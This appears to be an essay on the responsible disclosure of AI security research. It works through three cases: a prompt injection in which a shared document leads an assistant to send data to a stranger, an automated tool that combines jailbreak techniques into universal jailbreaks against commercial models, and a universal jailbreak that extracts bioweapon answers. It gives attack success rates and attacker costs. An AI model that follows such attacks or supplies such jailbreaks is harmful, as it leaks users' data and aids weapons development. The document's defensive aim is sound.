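The attack text is harmless in this product if the assistant can no longer contact unknown websites. If the vendor only retrained the model, a different wording may still work. The researcher can check by trying 50 rewordings on his own account. If one in ten rewordings still worked, the chance of all 50 failing would be about 0.5 per cent.

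Other vendors may sell assistants with the same fault, and an attacker who watched the recording would know to try the attack on them. The student should warn any vendor whose product he can show is affected and give it a short time to respond.

The people who would learn from the recording need to see the order of events: someone opens a shared document and asks an ordinary question, and the assistant sends data to a stranger. They also need to know which missing check made this possible, so they can see whether their own products have the same fault. They don't need the hidden text, because a developer who understands the fault can write a test for it. Customers also need the dates when the product was vulnerable, so they can search their records for leaks.

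The recording with the text blacked out, a paragraph on the design fault, and the dates would do all this with the least detail. If his 50 rewordings fail and the other vendors have fixed their products, he could add the text later for people who want to study it. If some of the rewordings succeed, he should tell customers that the fault remains and keep all the wordings private.

### An automated tool tested on live models

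A doctoral student writes a program that combines known jailbreak techniques, tries the combinations on four commercial models, and finds universal jailbreaks in two. In a similar project, FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and even random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini.

Each developer has to fix its own model, and blocking the prompts the program has already found wouldn't stop it from finding more. On models that fail this easily, a skilled attacker could build a similar program without much trouble. The student's version would save that attacker some programming, but it would give a beginner a tool they probably couldn't build themselves. Based on FAR.AI's costs, the beginner would then probably need less than $300 to break either of the weaker models.

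The program wouldn't help much against the two stronger models at first, but their clean results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If one attack in 500 worked, 1,500 independent attempts would all fail about 5 per cent of the time. Somebody could also add new techniques to the program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and that is one of the two models on which FAR.AI found none.

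Companies choosing a model mainly need the results. The student can publish how many jailbreaks she found on each model, what they cost, how she defined success and which broad types of technique she combined. Attackers can also use this information to decide which models to try, so she should give the developers a few weeks' warning before publishing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the whole field's security depends on its weakest models, which is a good reason to name them after the warning period.

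Small developers and students would also like to run the program. She could release a public version that contains only techniques all four developers now block, with a small practice model as its target, and give the developers the full version. This is safer than publishing a full version that works only with a model on the user's own computer, because a programmer could probably connect that version to a commercial chatbot in an afternoon. A company that wants to test its own chatbot more thoroughly could ask her to run the full program on it and send the company only the results.

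The public version would miss recent attacks, so a company whose chatbot passed the tests would know only that it resists older ones. That would still be useful to a company that has never tested its chatbot.

### A universal jailbreak for dangerous biology

A researcher finds a prompt that gets a hosted model to answer almost any question about making a biological weapon. The model's developer and any others whose hosted models are affected can train classifiers to block the prompt, but nobody can fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

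In May 2025, Anthropic said it worries most about universal jailbreaks in this field because it expects that someone trying to build such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A narrow jailbreak might provide one of those answers, but a universal one could keep providing them until the work was done. A single misuser in the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, who has some training in biology but cannot get past the safeguards alone, could cause a catastrophe.

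Students can learn how universal jailbreaks work without using dangerous biology questions. A lecturer could train a small model to refuse all questions about soup, which are harmless to answer, then have the class look for one prompt that gets it to answer 50 of them. The students would practise searching for a jailbreak, measuring how widely it works and training a classifier against it.

The researcher should never publish the prompt or the model's answers. She should stop testing as soon as she has enough evidence for a report, and send the prompt through a secure channel to the developer and to any other developer whose model she has good reason to think is vulnerable. She should also send it to government testers such as CAISI if the developer doesn't reply within a few days, or if the answers look dangerous enough that waiting would be reckless. The CJS scale doesn't cover biology,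 so a specialist without ties to the developer should judge the answers.

The public needs to know only that the developer had a serious failure and how it responded. A notice could give the model, the field, the specialist's grade, and the dates of the report and the fix. The notice should normally wait until the fix is in place, because announcing an unfixed jailbreak of this kind would encourage people to search for it. If the developer has still done nothing after a month, the researcher should keep the prompt private and press the government to act, even if the developer escapes public embarrassment for longer than it deserves.
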